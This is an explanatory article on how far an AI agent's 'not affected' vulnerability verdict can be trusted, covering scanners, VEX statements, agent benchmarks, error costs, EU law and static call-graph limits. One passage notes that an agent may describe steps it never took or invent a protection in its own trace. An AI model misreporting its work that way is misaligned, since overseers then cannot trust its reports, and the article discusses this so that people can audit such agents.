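# Trusting an AI agent's claim that a system is not affected

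## What does "not affected" mean, and who says so?

A not-affected claim is a statement that attackers cannot exploit a known vulnerability in a particular product or system. Suppliers and security teams need these statements because most programs include dependencies, which are libraries that other people wrote. When a flaw in a library is published, every program that depends on it might be exploitable. Human analysts have usually checked by reading the program and the library. AI agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and search the web, now do part of this work, and at least one commercial product automatically turns the agent's conclusion into a formal statement.

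### Vulnerability records and scanner alerts

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999, is a public catalogue of known security flaws. The MITRE corporation maintains it with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Each flaw has its own identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, a missing length check in the OpenSSL encryption library that lets a remote attacker read a server's memory. The US standards institute NIST then adds details to many of these records in its National Vulnerability Database, including a machine-readable list of the products and versions at risk, as its *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains.

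A scanner compares that kind of list with an inventory of the product. The usual inventory is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the NSA (2026) describes as a "list of ingredients". Suppose the database marks every version of the Python image library Pillow below 10.3.0 as vulnerable, and the inventory shows Pillow 9.5.0. The scanner finds the name, compares the version numbers and raises an alert. It does not check whether or how the program uses Pillow.

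Most alerts of this kind turn out to be irrelevant. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, ran two popular scanners on 16 open-source projects in Rust, Python, PHP and Ruby and inspected the source code behind each of the 113 alerts. They confirmed nine; the other 92.0% were false. Ten of the false alerts came from a single Ruby support library, activesupport 3.0.1. Nearly all ten concerned attacks over HTTP, and the project never imported the vulnerable modules. The sample is small, and the inspection tested whether each project used the vulnerable code, not whether an attack would succeed, so the nine confirmed alerts may not all be exploitable. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a similar pattern in add-on packages for AI agents. Of the 1,555 packages that had a dependency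 with a known vulnerability, only 47 (3.0%) had a path by which the vulnerable code could run.

A lack of alerts is weak evidence too that a system is not affected. NIST (2026) reports that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 it has added product lists promptly only to the records it ranks as most important. A scanner that relies on those lists can miss a vulnerable library because nobody has added the list to the record.

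### Four questions between a match and an attack

To find out whether an alert matters, someone has to check whether the product contains the component, whether its copy includes the vulnerable code, whether that code can run, and whether an attacker can trigger the flaw. If the answer to any of these is no, the product is not affected.

People often confuse "reachable" with "exploitable". Code is reachable if some run from the program's entry points can execute it. It is exploitable if an attacker can also trigger the flaw under the system's real configuration. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing AI agents that do this work, gives two conditions for exploitability. A path that an attacker controls must lead from the application's exposed surface to the vulnerable code, and the program must be able to enter a state that triggers the flaw.

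Their two examples show the difference. The web server nginx 1.4.7 ships with OpenSSL 1.0.1f, which contains Heartbleed. Anyone who can open an encrypted connection to the server can send it the malformed message, so nginx is affected. The database MongoDB 8.2.6 includes an old copy of the compression library Brotli with a known flaw, CVE-2020-36846, and the program contains a route to the faulty code. But MongoDB's default compressors for network messages are snappy, zstd and zlib, so an attacker's message doesn't reach the Brotli code. Barsch and colleagues label MongoDB not affected, and the label holds for that default. An operator can change the list on the command line or in a configuration file, and someone would then have to check again whether MongoDB is affected.

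One working attack can be enough to show that a system is affected. Showing that it is "not affected" is harder, because the claim that code never runs must hold for every possible run of the program, and the claim that an attacker cannot trigger it must hold for every input the attacker might send. Barsch and colleagues note that security researchers consider it impossible, in general, to prove that a vulnerability cannot be exploited. They ask instead for evidence that a human analyst can weigh, such as a patched version number or a precondition that the system does not meet.

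### What a VEX statement contains

The standard way to publish whether a vulnerability affects a product is a machine-readable statement called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) defines its parts as one vulnerability, one or more products, and one of four statuses. A common reason to issue a statement is to record that a product is not affected even though it contains an affected component.

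CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), a collection of use cases, illustrates the statuses with an imaginary supplier and Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j. The supplier lists version 4.2 of one product as "not affected" because it removed the Java class with the vulnerable code before shipping. Version 1.0 of another product is "affected", and the statement has to include an action for customers, in this case updating to version 1.1. Version 1.1 is "fixed". A third product is "under investigation" until the supplier finishes its analysis.

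A "not affected" status requires the author to give a reason, either in free text or by choosing one of five standard justifications. CISA's separate guide to these justifications, *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), gives examples of each, and they correspond closely to the four questions above.

The justification `component_not_present` means that the product does not include the library. For example, a product written in Python and Elixir, with no Java in it, cannot contain Log4j. The justification `vulnerable_code_not_present` means that the product includes the library but not its faulty code, for instance because the compiler removed the faulty function.

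`Vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` means that the product ships the faulty code but can never execute it. CISA again uses Heartbleed as its example. An application that used OpenSSL only to generate secure random numbers was not vulnerable, because the random-number function never calls the part of the library that contains the Heartbleed flaw. CISA warns analysts who use this justification not to assume a single path of execution, since an attacker may be able to divert it.

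The remaining two justifications apply to code that may well run. CISA explains both with EternalBlue, a flaw in Windows file sharing. `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` means that the attacker cannot influence the code in a way that triggers the flaw. In CISA's example, the device's file-sharing ports are disabled and its user cannot enable them. `inline_mitigations_already_exist` means that the attacker might influence the code, but a built-in protection stops the attack. In this example, the port is enabled, but a firewall inside the device blocks access to it from the network, and the user cannot reconfigure the firewall. The protection must be one that neither attackers nor users can switch off, so MongoDB's compressor list, an ordinary setting, would not fit this justification well.

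The supplier or anyone else can write a VEX statement. CISA (2023) describes whether and when to issue one as a business decision for most suppliers. The document's author must be a person or an organisation and is responsible for its content. Any software that helped to generate the statement is listed in a separate, optional field. An AI agent therefore cannot be the author of a VEX document, and whoever publishes the agent's verdict is responsible for it.

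Nothing in the format checks whether the verdict is true. Zhou and colleagues stress that VEX is a means of communication and does no analysis, so it moves the work of sorting alerts from the customer to the author. CISA says that the status and its justification are assertions, which the reader may accept or not, and that a status is not meant as a "discussion-ending declaration". The assertion covers only one known vulnerability, not attacks that chain it with undiscovered flaws. It also may no longer hold after the next release. In the use cases, CISA cautions suppliers against claiming that "all versions" of a Rust program are safe from a Java flaw, because a later version might use Java.

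An index kept by the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL held about 291,000 VEX records in late August 2026. One of them, a record from the software company Red Hat on a flaw in a Java monitoring library, lists 19 product entries as affected and seven as not affected.

### How an AI agent reaches a verdict

*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) is a test set of 75 real cases. In each case, the agent receives a complete codebase and a CVE identifier, but no advisory text, list of suspicious files or call graph (a map of which functions can call which others). The median codebase has about 273,000 lines, so the agent has to choose where to look rather than read everything.

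The agent first finds the advisory online to learn which versions and functions are vulnerable. It then checks the project's dependency files for the installed version. If that version is vulnerable, the agent searches the source code for uses of the vulnerable function and traces the calls to see whether outside input can reach it. It reads the configuration for settings that would block the path. Finally, it returns a status, a reason from a fixed list and a written trace of what it inspected. The list Shi and colleagues use for scoring adapts CISA's vocabulary to four reasons: the code is absent, the code is unreachable, the attack needs a setting that is off by default, or the attack needs an environment the project does not provide.

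The agent's instructions include a model answer about a flaw in Pillow's `ImageMath.eval` function. The project's lock file, which records the exact version of each dependency, lists Pillow 9.5.0, which is old enough to be vulnerable. A text search for "ImageMath" in the project's source folder finds nothing. The project uses Pillow only to open images and make thumbnails, and neither operation reaches the faulty function. The verdict is therefore "code not reachable". This argument is sensible, but the search covered only the project's own source, so it would have missed another installed library calling `ImageMath.eval` on the project's behalf.

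Shi and colleagues also tell the agent to treat the job as static analysis, working from the files and not from a running system. Its verdict therefore applies to the project under documented or default conditions, which may differ from those in a particular company's deployment.

*LLM agents for vulnerability identification and verification of CVEs*, by ZeMicheal, Chen and colleagues, presented an NVIDIA system of this kind as early as October 2024. It divided the work among several models. One wrote a checklist for the vulnerability, an agent worked through the list with search and lookup tools, and further models condensed the findings and assigned a VEX justification. In the sample run, the flaw affected versions of NumPy before 1.19. The agent found that version 1.22.2 was installed, confirmed with a comparison tool that this was outside the vulnerable range, and stopped. The researchers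 had built the comparison tool because the model struggled to work out that version 1.9.1 comes before 1.10.

Red Hat now sells a similar workflow, built with NVIDIA's tools. When its agent concludes that an alert is false, the product automatically writes a VEX file, and a companion product reads the file and silences the alert. An organisation that runs it this way issues and accepts its own claim in the same step.

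The written trace is supposed to let a person check the verdict, but the agent writes the trace itself and may describe steps it never took. Barsch and colleagues therefore record every file access, command and web request separately. They also point out that an agent can support an "affected" verdict with a demonstration attack, but a "not affected" verdict looks the same whether the agent searched carefully, gave up early, overlooked the path or made up a protection.

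### Counting the mistakes

Researchers in this field generally judge an agent's answers against an expert's judgement, but experts disagree. When the five annotators of VEX-Bench independently labelled the same 15 cases, their agreement was 0.667 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled their criteria only after discussing their differences. ZeMicheal and colleagues also found that human analysts frequently disagreed about both the verdict and its justification.

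The table shows an invented queue of 100 alerts with agreed answers. In this queue, 30 of the alerts are real, a proportion close to that in VEX-Bench, where 29.3% of the cases are truly affected.

| | Truly affected | Truly not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reports "affected" | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Agent reports "not affected" | 6 | 62 | 68 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The six affected systems that the agent cleared are false negatives, and the eight harmless alerts that it reported as affected are false alarms. Recall is the share of truly affected cases that the agent reports as affected, here 24 of 30, or 80%. It matters to someone who wants to know how many real threats get past the agent. The false omission rate is the share of "not affected" verdicts that are wrong, here 6 of 68, or about 9%. Someone deciding whether to believe one such verdict needs this rate.

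The overall accuracy of 86% in the table can be misleading, because an agent that answered "not affected" to all 100 alerts without opening a file would still score 70%, with a recall of zero. Authors also use "false positive rate" to mean different things. Zhou and colleagues mean the share of alerts that are false, which for this agent's "affected" reports would be 8 of 32, or 25%. In statistics it normally means the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, which would be 8 of 70, or about 11%.

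The false omission rate depends on the share of alerts that are real as well as on the agent. Suppose only 10 of the 100 alerts were real and the agent kept the same recall and false positive rate. It would miss two real cases and correctly clear about 80 harmless ones. Its false omission rate would fall from 9% to about 2%, even though it was no better at reading code.

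## Why can a wrong "not affected" cost more than a false alarm?

A wrong "not affected" can do more damage than a false alarm, and it can also last longer. Someone usually clears up a false alarm by reading the code, but a wrong "not affected" can go uncorrected until an attacker finds the system.

### What happens after each mistake

Suppose an agent reports that a harmless alert is real. The alert goes to an analyst, who sees that the program never calls the faulty function and closes the case. The mistake wastes perhaps an hour of work. It does more harm if the team skips the check and rushes out an update that breaks something. Usually, though, somebody checks the alert and learns that the agent was wrong.

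If the agent clears a system that is in fact affected, the alert leaves the queue and nothing in the normal routine brings it back. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) describes a "not reachable" verdict as "an instruction to stop looking" at the finding. The team then has no particular reason to install the patch. The flaw is already public, so attackers can study it and write tools to exploit it for as long as the system stays unpatched.

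A wrong "not affected" does not always lead to harm. A routine update may replace the library a month later, or no attacker may ever try to exploit it. Because many misses are harmless and a few are very bad, the average harm is much harder to estimate than the hour an analyst spends on a false alarm. The team's experience does not help much, because it can count the false alarms it has closed but not the real cases it never saw. If the team rewrites the agent's instructions after every false alarm, it may teach the agent to dismiss more alerts without noticing the resulting harm.

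A supplier's wrong "not affected" can suppress the same alert at every customer that relies on it. A wrong "affected" spreads in the same way, but usually results in an unnecessary update. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) calls it "common and reasonable" to treat a supplier's statements about its own products as authoritative, but also warns companies that build on other people's components not to assume that a component's status carries over to their own product.

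### Two suppliers that reversed their statements

Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021, and thousands of customers immediately asked their suppliers whether they were at risk. The flaw was easy to exploit. An attacker who could get a specially written message into a program's log could make Log4j download and run code from the attacker's server, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities.

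The security company Palo Alto Networks sells Panorama, a system that manages its firewalls and collects their logs. The revision history in the VEX file from Palo Alto Networks (2021) shows how the company's answer changed:

| Date in 2021 | What the company said about Panorama |
|---|---|
| 10 December | "confirmed to be unaffected" |
| 13 December | Impact under investigation |
| 15 December | Some versions open to remote code execution |
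| 20 December | Fixes available |

The company published the first answer about six and a half hours after its initial notice. That answer stood for three days, and customers waited another week for a fix. On 15 December the company also said it had finished evaluating all its products and services. The next day it added another affected program, a command-line tool for matching sensitive data.

According to Palo Alto Networks' *Impact of Log4j Vulnerabilities*, some Panorama appliances were at risk because Panorama includes the search engine Elasticsearch, which uses Log4j. Whether an appliance was at risk depended on its software version, the mode it ran in and whether it had belonged to a group of log collectors. Version 10.1 also included Elasticsearch and a 2.x release of Log4j, but the company lists it as not affected, so an analyst could not have determined whether an appliance was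 affected just by finding Log4j in it. The company knew of no attacks that had used the flaw against Panorama.

Corrections also take time to reach people who rely on someone else's summary. On 16 December, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, published *Security Advisory 2021-071* (2021) on Panorama. It updated its list of affected products on 21 December, several days after Palo Alto Networks added the command-line tool.

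Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, had to make a similar correction in the same week. Atlassian (2021) wrote on its customer forum that none of its on-premises products, which customers install on their own machines, were vulnerable to Log4Shell. On 14 December a customer asked about the Elasticsearch that Atlassian recommended for Bitbucket, its system for storing source code, and an employee promised an update soon. The next day, a support employee announced on Atlassian Community (2021) that the company had revised its advisory to cover Bitbucket and Elasticsearch.

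The revised text, Atlassian's *Multiple Products Security Advisory*, says that Bitbucket Server and Data Center were vulnerable through their bundled Elasticsearch. The danger was smaller than in Panorama. Atlassian cites Elastic, Elasticsearch's developer, as saying that attackers could not run code this way, though they might be able to extract information. The fix was still awkward because licensing changes prevented Atlassian from shipping a newer Elasticsearch. Atlassian instead released versions of Bitbucket that switched off the dangerous feature, and customers on Windows had to change the setting by hand. The forum post kept its original sentence, and customer comments below it are dated as late as December 2022.

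In both cases, people who knew the product well gave the wrong answer, and no AI agent was involved. Both companies corrected themselves within days, probably because so many people were asking. A mistaken verdict on an obscure flaw, filed in a company's internal queue, would not get that much attention. The known reversals are also a biased sample, because an uncorrected wrong statement looks the same as a right one.

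When a new vulnerability appears, CISA's later guide recommends that the supplier take the safer step of publishing "under investigation" first, then change the status once it has an answer. The supplier can also renew the timestamp on an old statement to confirm that it still holds. This would have been useful during Log4Shell, because the facts about the flaw kept changing. CERT/CC records that the first repaired version, Log4j 2.15.0, was incomplete and that some early workarounds were less effective than first thought. The software-testing company Veracode, for example, declared itself unaffected as of 12 December because it had moved to 2.15.0. By 22 December it had moved again, to 2.16.0 or 2.17.0.

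### What the law attaches to the claim

In the European Union, a not-affected claim can also have legal consequences. The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to put products on the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions. A manufacturer that finds a published flaw in one of its dependencies therefore has to decide whether the flaw is exploitable in its product, which is much the same question that the author of a VEX statement answers. If it wrongly decides that the flaw is not, it may sell a product that breaks the rule.

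That requirement applies from 11 December 2027. The Act's reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. An earlier "not affected" verdict does not release the manufacturer from these duties, but it may leave the manufacturer less prepared to meet them because its staff stopped looking at the flaw. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its essential requirements or the manufacturer's main duties.

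Contracts can create similar obligations. CISA says that a customer may require its supplier to provide VEX information, and that governments could require it in sectors with safety regulations.

### When is it worth dismissing an alert?

A team that investigated every alert would never dismiss a real one, but it might have no time for anything else. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard rule for such choices, which is to take the action with the lowest expected cost, even when that means acting against the more likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because it would lose so much if the payment were fraudulent.

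Let *p* be the probability that the system is affected. Let C_alarm be the cost of pursuing a harmless alert and C_miss the cost of dismissing a real one. If the team dismisses the alert, its expected cost is *p* × C_miss. If the team pursues it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_alarm. Dismissing is cheaper when

*p* × C_miss < (1 − *p*) × C_alarm,

which rearranges to

*p* < C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

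*Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the same threshold, FP / (FP + FN), where FP is the cost of a false positive and FN is the cost of a false negative.

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, the team should dismiss an alert only if the chance that it is real is below 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If a miss costs 9, that threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. For an alert with a 5% chance of being real, pursuing it has an expected cost of 0.95 in both cases. Dismissing it has an expected cost of 4.95 if a miss costs 99, but only 0.45 if a miss costs 9. One organisation could therefore be right to accept a "not affected" verdict while another, with the same evidence but a higher cost for a miss, would be right to keep looking.

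The rule also applies to the previous section's invented queue of 100 alerts, where the agent reported "not affected" 68 times and was wrong six times. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless check, accepting all 68 verdicts does as much harm as 594 needless checks, while checking them all would waste only 62. If a miss is only nine times as bad, accepting them does as much harm as 54 needless checks, so the team does slightly better by trusting the agent. In the version of the queue with only ten real alerts, the agent misses two. At 99 to one, those misses are as bad as 198 needless checks, while checking all the verdicts would waste only about 80. The false omission rate there is about 2%, which is too high for a team that needs 1%.

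These calculations depend on measuring both costs from the same baseline. Elkan shows how easily people use different baselines and get contradictory figures. C_miss should be the extra cost of missing a real case compared with catching it. Suppose a team spends five hours confirming and patching a real vulnerability, and missing one causes damage worth 104 hours of work on average. C_miss is then 99 hours, because catching the vulnerability would also have taken five hours of work.

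The simple formula also assumes that the team knows both costs and, as Ling and Sheng state explicitly, that they are the same for every alert. The second assumption rarely holds in security, where a missed flaw in a public payment server could do far more damage than the same flaw in an internal test tool. Elkan allows the costs to differ from case to case, as when a bank's loss depends on the size of the payment. A security team could likewise set a lower threshold for its most exposed systems.

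The formula also assumes that investigating an alert reveals the truth, but human analysts make mistakes too. If they recognised 80% of the real cases they looked at, checking would prevent only 80% of the damage, and the 1% threshold would rise to about 1.25%. The formula allows only two choices, although a team might have an intermediate step that takes little work, such as asking for one more piece of evidence.

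The hardest assumption to meet is that *p* is accurate. An agent's stated confidence can serve as *p* only if it is well calibrated, and telling the agent how harmful a miss would be does not guarantee that it will adjust its verdicts sensibly. A plain VEX status contains no probability. In the CERT/CC record, the Linux company SUSE wrote that a component of one of its products included Log4j but was "likely not user reachable". A VEX statement could include that "likely" only in its free-text explanation, which a scanner that reads just the status would ignore.

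*p* also changes with the share of alerts that are real, as in the two versions of the queue. Elkan proves a formula for updating *p* that holds if affected and unaffected systems each still look like earlier systems of the same kind. A team that applied the error rate from a published test unchanged to its own alerts could end up on the wrong side of its threshold.

### How false alarms cause misses

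The formula treats each alert separately, as if an analyst checked the hundredth as carefully as the first. But people who receive many false alarms often stop paying attention, which is known as alert fatigue. Zhou and colleagues argue that developers who must check many irrelevant alerts become more likely to overlook the dangerous ones, so noisy scanning can make software less secure. They cite earlier work on alert fatigue and did not measure the effect themselves.

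Scanners can raise many false alarms. Grype, one of the scanners in the study, raised 5,615 alerts in 496 projects, with an average of more than 20 in each affected Ruby project. In a smaller sample checked by hand, 92.0% of the alerts were false, so a developer would have had to examine about 13 alerts to find each real one. Alerts can also remain after a flaw is fixed. Palo Alto Networks fixed Panorama by deleting the faulty Java class but left Log4j's version number unchanged, so a scanner that only compares versions would still report the flaw.

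Zhou and colleagues then tested a simple filter that kept an alert only if the project used the specific function listed as faulty in the vulnerability report. This cut the alerts from 113 to 42 and kept all nine that they had confirmed as real. They report that the filter removed 61.9% of the false alarms, but by their own counts it removed 71 of the 104, or 68.3%. Those 71 were 62.8% of all the alerts. A developer using the filter would examine about five alerts for each real one.

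It is less clear whether the filter is safe. To decide which alerts were real, the researchers searched for uses of the faulty function whenever the report named one. If their search missed a real case, the filter would probably have missed it too, and the experiment would not have revealed the error. They acknowledge that they may have missed some vulnerabilities and that they did not deal with code that a program loads or selects only while running.

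Zhou and colleagues also automated the check for 12 popular projects in the programming language Go, whose vulnerability database lists the affected functions in a form that software can read. The analysis found that only 31 of 121 alerts concerned reachable code, which reduced the number of alerts by 74.4%. For the monitoring system Prometheus, the reduction was 90%. Most databases for other languages describe the affected functions only in prose, if at all, which makes the check hard to automate. They counted the 90 removed alerts as false positives but do not report independently checking that all 90 were harmless.

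The dismissal rule shows how much that check matters. In the 113-alert experiment, the filter spared developers 71 investigations. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a single real case among those 71 would cancel the whole saving. If it does nine times as much, the filter could dismiss seven real cases and still roughly break even.

Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) studied about three million releases of Java packages in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*. Roughly 1.1 million of these depended, directly or through other packages, on something with a known vulnerability, but only about 1.2% of that group had a path of calls leading to the vulnerable code. Although few of these matches were relevant, they designed their analysis to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. For example, they assumed that outside code might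 call any method that a package had not marked as private.

They argue that false negatives can be "more expensive and dangerous" in security work. If an analysis wrongly labels a method safe, people keep using it and may come to harm, whereas an expert can review a false alarm by hand. They did not estimate the consequences of either mistake. They also cite Nielsen, Torp and Møller, who studied security scanning for JavaScript programs and thought a few false negatives were probably preferable to many false positives.

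The disagreement is partly about whether the experts have time for the review. If they do, a false alarm takes little more than an hour of work, and Mir and colleagues are right to accept many of them. If they don't, each extra alarm also makes it more likely that someone will overlook a real one, and C_alarm has to include that risk. Suppose that every hundred false alarms led a tired analyst to wrongly dismiss one additional real case. If a miss counts as 99, each false alarm would then count as about 2 instead of 1. The dismissal threshold would rise from 1% to about 2%, so alert fatigue on this scale would justify dismissing more alerts, but not many more.

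An alert that an analyst skips on a busy day normally stays on the list, where a colleague or a later audit may still find it. A filter that moves doubtful alerts to the bottom of the list saves nearly as much attention as one that deletes them, and the team can still correct a mistake.

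## Can static analysis show that vulnerable code is never reached?

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. It can show that vulnerable code is never reached, but only if it accounts for every call the program could make. Tools for ordinary programs usually leave out calls that are hard to work out from the code. In studies of real programs, they have missed from about a tenth to well over half of the functions that ran.

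### From entry points to a path

A reachability tool needs entry points, the places where execution can begin, such as a program's main function. It builds a call graph, whose nodes are functions and whose edges are possible calls between them. It then follows the edges from the entry points to find every function it can reach. If the vulnerable function is among them, the tool reports "reachable" and can usually show the chain of calls. Otherwise it reports "not reachable".

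The search is easy, so most mistakes come from the entry points and the graph. The graph may lack an edge for a call that the program can make. If every real route to the vulnerable function includes a missing edge, the tool wrongly reports "not reachable". The graph may also contain an edge for a call that no run can make, which may lead the tool to wrongly report "reachable".

Helm, Keidel and colleagues (2024), in *Total Recall?*, define two percentages for these mistakes. If *G* is the set of calls that the program can really make and *S* is the set of calls in the static graph, then

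precision = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*S*| and recall = |*S* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|.

A sound analysis has a recall of 100%, because its graph has no missing edges. A precise analysis has few spurious edges in its graph. A not-affected claim depends mainly on soundness, because an unsound tool, even a precise one, may label code that runs every day as unreachable. A sound but imprecise tool raises many false alarms, but its "not reachable" verdicts are correct.

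Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A call graph that connects every function to every other has no missing edges, but it can never be used to show that vulnerable code is unreachable.

### Why no algorithm can always answer

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether a given function can run. Suppose one could. Given any program Q that never calls the function `vulnerable`, we could write a new program that runs Q and then calls `vulnerable`. The new program reaches `vulnerable` only if Q finishes, so the checker would also determine whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program. Helm and colleagues cite Henry Gordon Rice's more general 1953 theorem for the same conclusion about call graphs.

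The proof means that any tool that works on every program must sometimes be wrong or return "unknown". A tool can still give a correct answer for a particular program, and many cases are easy. Designers can choose which mistake the tool makes. A sound tool treats a doubtful call as possible, so it sometimes reports unreachable code as reachable.

### A call through a table

This Python program uses two libraries, `archive` and `images`. Suppose that `archive.extract` and `images.render` each have a published flaw.

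```python
import sys, archive, images
def unpack(data):
    archive.extract(data)
def preview(data):
    images.render(data)
imports = {"run": unpack}
exports = {"run": preview}
def main():
    imports["run"](sys.stdin.read())
main()
```

The program stores the function `unpack` in a table called `imports`, under the name "run". Later, `main` looks up "run" in that table and calls the function it finds, so every execution reaches `archive.extract`. The program also stores `preview` in a different table but never calls it, so no execution reaches `images.render`.

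A tool that records only direct calls draws an edge when the code names the function it calls. It draws an edge from `unpack` to `archive.extract`, but not from `main` to `unpack`, because the ninth line looks up the function in a table by key instead of naming it. The search therefore stops at `main`, and the tool reports that the vulnerable code in both libraries is never reached.

A tool that matches by name links the call to every function that the program stores under "run" in any table. This adds the missing edge to `unpack` and a false edge to `preview`, so the tool reports both libraries as reachable. A tool that tracks values records which function went into which table and draws only the correct edge.

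| How the tool draws edges | Edges from `main` | `archive.extract` | `images.render` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls only | none | not reachable (wrong) | not reachable (right) |
| Matching by name | `unpack`, `preview` | reachable (right) | reachable (wrong) |
| Tracking values | `unpack` | reachable (right) | not reachable (right) |

The tool that records only direct calls is correct about `images.render` by luck, because it would have reported the same result if `main` had used the other table.

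*PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python tool that tracks values in this way. The tool works out which functions each variable, parameter or table entry might hold, and repeats the process until the results stop changing. The researchers compared it with two older tools on a short program that passes either an `encrypt` or a `decrypt` function to a method, which then calls it. Both older tools missed those calls, and one of them, Depends, produced an empty graph until the researchers rewrote part of the program.

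Tracking values becomes less exact when the program chooses which function to call while it runs. If `main` took the key from the command line, a sound tool would have to assume the user might pick any function in the table. If the program read the function's name from a downloaded file, nothing in the code would limit the choice.

### Choosing which edges to draw

In Java and similar languages, this uncertainty affects a large share of calls. Suppose a program calls `codec.decode(data)`, and the classes Zip, Gzip and Brotli each have their own `decode` method. The program creates Zip and Gzip objects but stores only a Zip object in `codec`.

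Class hierarchy analysis (CHA) uses only the relationships between classes, so it draws edges to all three `decode` methods. Rapid type analysis (RTA) keeps only classes that the program instantiates somewhere, which leaves Zip and Gzip. Control-flow analysis tracks which objects can end up in `codec` and keeps only Zip. If the flaw is in Brotli's method, CHA raises a false alarm and the other two don't. If it is in Gzip's, only control-flow analysis avoids the false alarm.

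In theory, each refinement removes spurious edges and leaves the real ones. Helm and colleagues tested this on four Java programs. They recorded the calls each program made while processing a large collection of input files, plus inputs added by hand and with a fuzzer (a tool that randomly changes inputs to trigger new behaviour). They compared these records with graphs from four analysis frameworks. The table shows some of the results for Batik, a toolkit for vector images. It counts methods (Java's term for functions), and the analysis includes Java's own libraries. 0-CFA is a simple form of control-flow analysis.

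| Approach and framework | Precision | Recall | Methods in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHA, OPAL | 7.3% | 97.6% | 194,100 |
| CHA, WALA | 9.0% | 91.6% | 147,100 |
| RTA, WALA | 10.5% | 92.8% | 127,300 |
| RTA, OPAL | 40.1% | 63.4% | 22,800 |
| 0-CFA, OPAL | 44.6% | 62.3% | 20,200 |
| 0-CFA, Doop | 48.8% | 65.4% | 19,300 |

The true precision may be higher, because the runs may not have triggered everything the program can do. Even so, the small graphs omit real methods along with spurious ones. OPAL's 0-CFA graph is about a tenth the size of its CHA graph, but it lacks more than a third of the methods that ran.

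The algorithm's name does not reliably predict the result. RTA found 92.8% of the executed methods in one framework and 63.4% in another. WALA's RTA also found more executed methods than WALA's CHA, which should be impossible if RTA only removes edges from CHA's call graph.

*Detecting Call Graph Unsoundness without Ground Truth* (Zhong, Wold and Windmann, 2026) uses such contradictions to test call graphs without knowing the true graph. If a supposedly more precise graph contains an edge that the coarser graph lacks, at least one of them is wrong. The paper found that four Java frameworks often violate the expected order, especially with newer language features.

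In one example, a short program stores a lambda (an unnamed function) in a variable and then calls it. The lambda calls a method named `doSomething`. With its default settings, the framework Soot misses this call and marks `doSomething` as unreachable, while WALA handles it correctly. An analyst who ran both tools would notice the disagreement. But if both tools agreed, the verdict could still be wrong, because they might have missed the same call.

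### Calls that the code does not show

The hardest calls to find are those that don't appear in the program's code as ordinary calls. In reflection, a program supplies the name of a class or method as text, and the language's runtime system looks it up. Helm and colleagues' test program starts Xerces, an XML library, this way. It puts the name of a Xerces class in a system setting, which Java reads to create the object. None of the 0-CFA tools could follow this step, so their graphs contained no methods from the library's core package, and they would have reported any flaw there as unreachable. The CHA tools, which don't rely on tracing where an object came from, found about 99% of the executed methods in that package.

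Frameworks cause a similar problem because they call the program's code. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Android app that starts a background task by calling `execute()`. Android then runs the app's `doInBackground` method and then its `onPostExecute` method, but the app's own code never calls either. A tool can only find these calls if it also analyses Android or if the tool's developers have listed the connection by hand.

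Such lists are hard to keep complete. An earlier project, EdgeMiner, collected these callbacks automatically by analysing Android. Samhi and colleagues compared its list with the 1,082,265 different methods that ran in their experiment and found only 379 matches. This probably understates the list's value, since each callback may call many other methods that a tool could then find by itself. But apps also use frameworks such as Flutter and Unity, which EdgeMiner did not analyse.

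Some calls pass through code in another language, or through code that isn't available until the program runs. For example, JavaScript's `eval` function runs text as code. A sound tool would have to assume that unknown text could do almost anything, so it could rule out very little code as unreachable.

Static call graphs may miss calls mainly for reasons other than reflection, which gets much of the blame. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (Sui, Dietrich and colleagues, 2020) traced the calls missing from the graphs of real Java programs. These more often involved an object obtained from code written in another language, or a method called by the Java runtime itself, than a call made by reflection. An analyst who searches a codebase for reflection and finds none has therefore ruled out only some of the causes of missing calls.

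### Where the search starts

The choice of entry points can change the verdict even if the graph is perfect. The ten-line program above never calls `preview`, so `images.render` is unreachable when the file runs as an application. If other programs import the file as a library, they can call `preview`, which makes `images.render` reachable.

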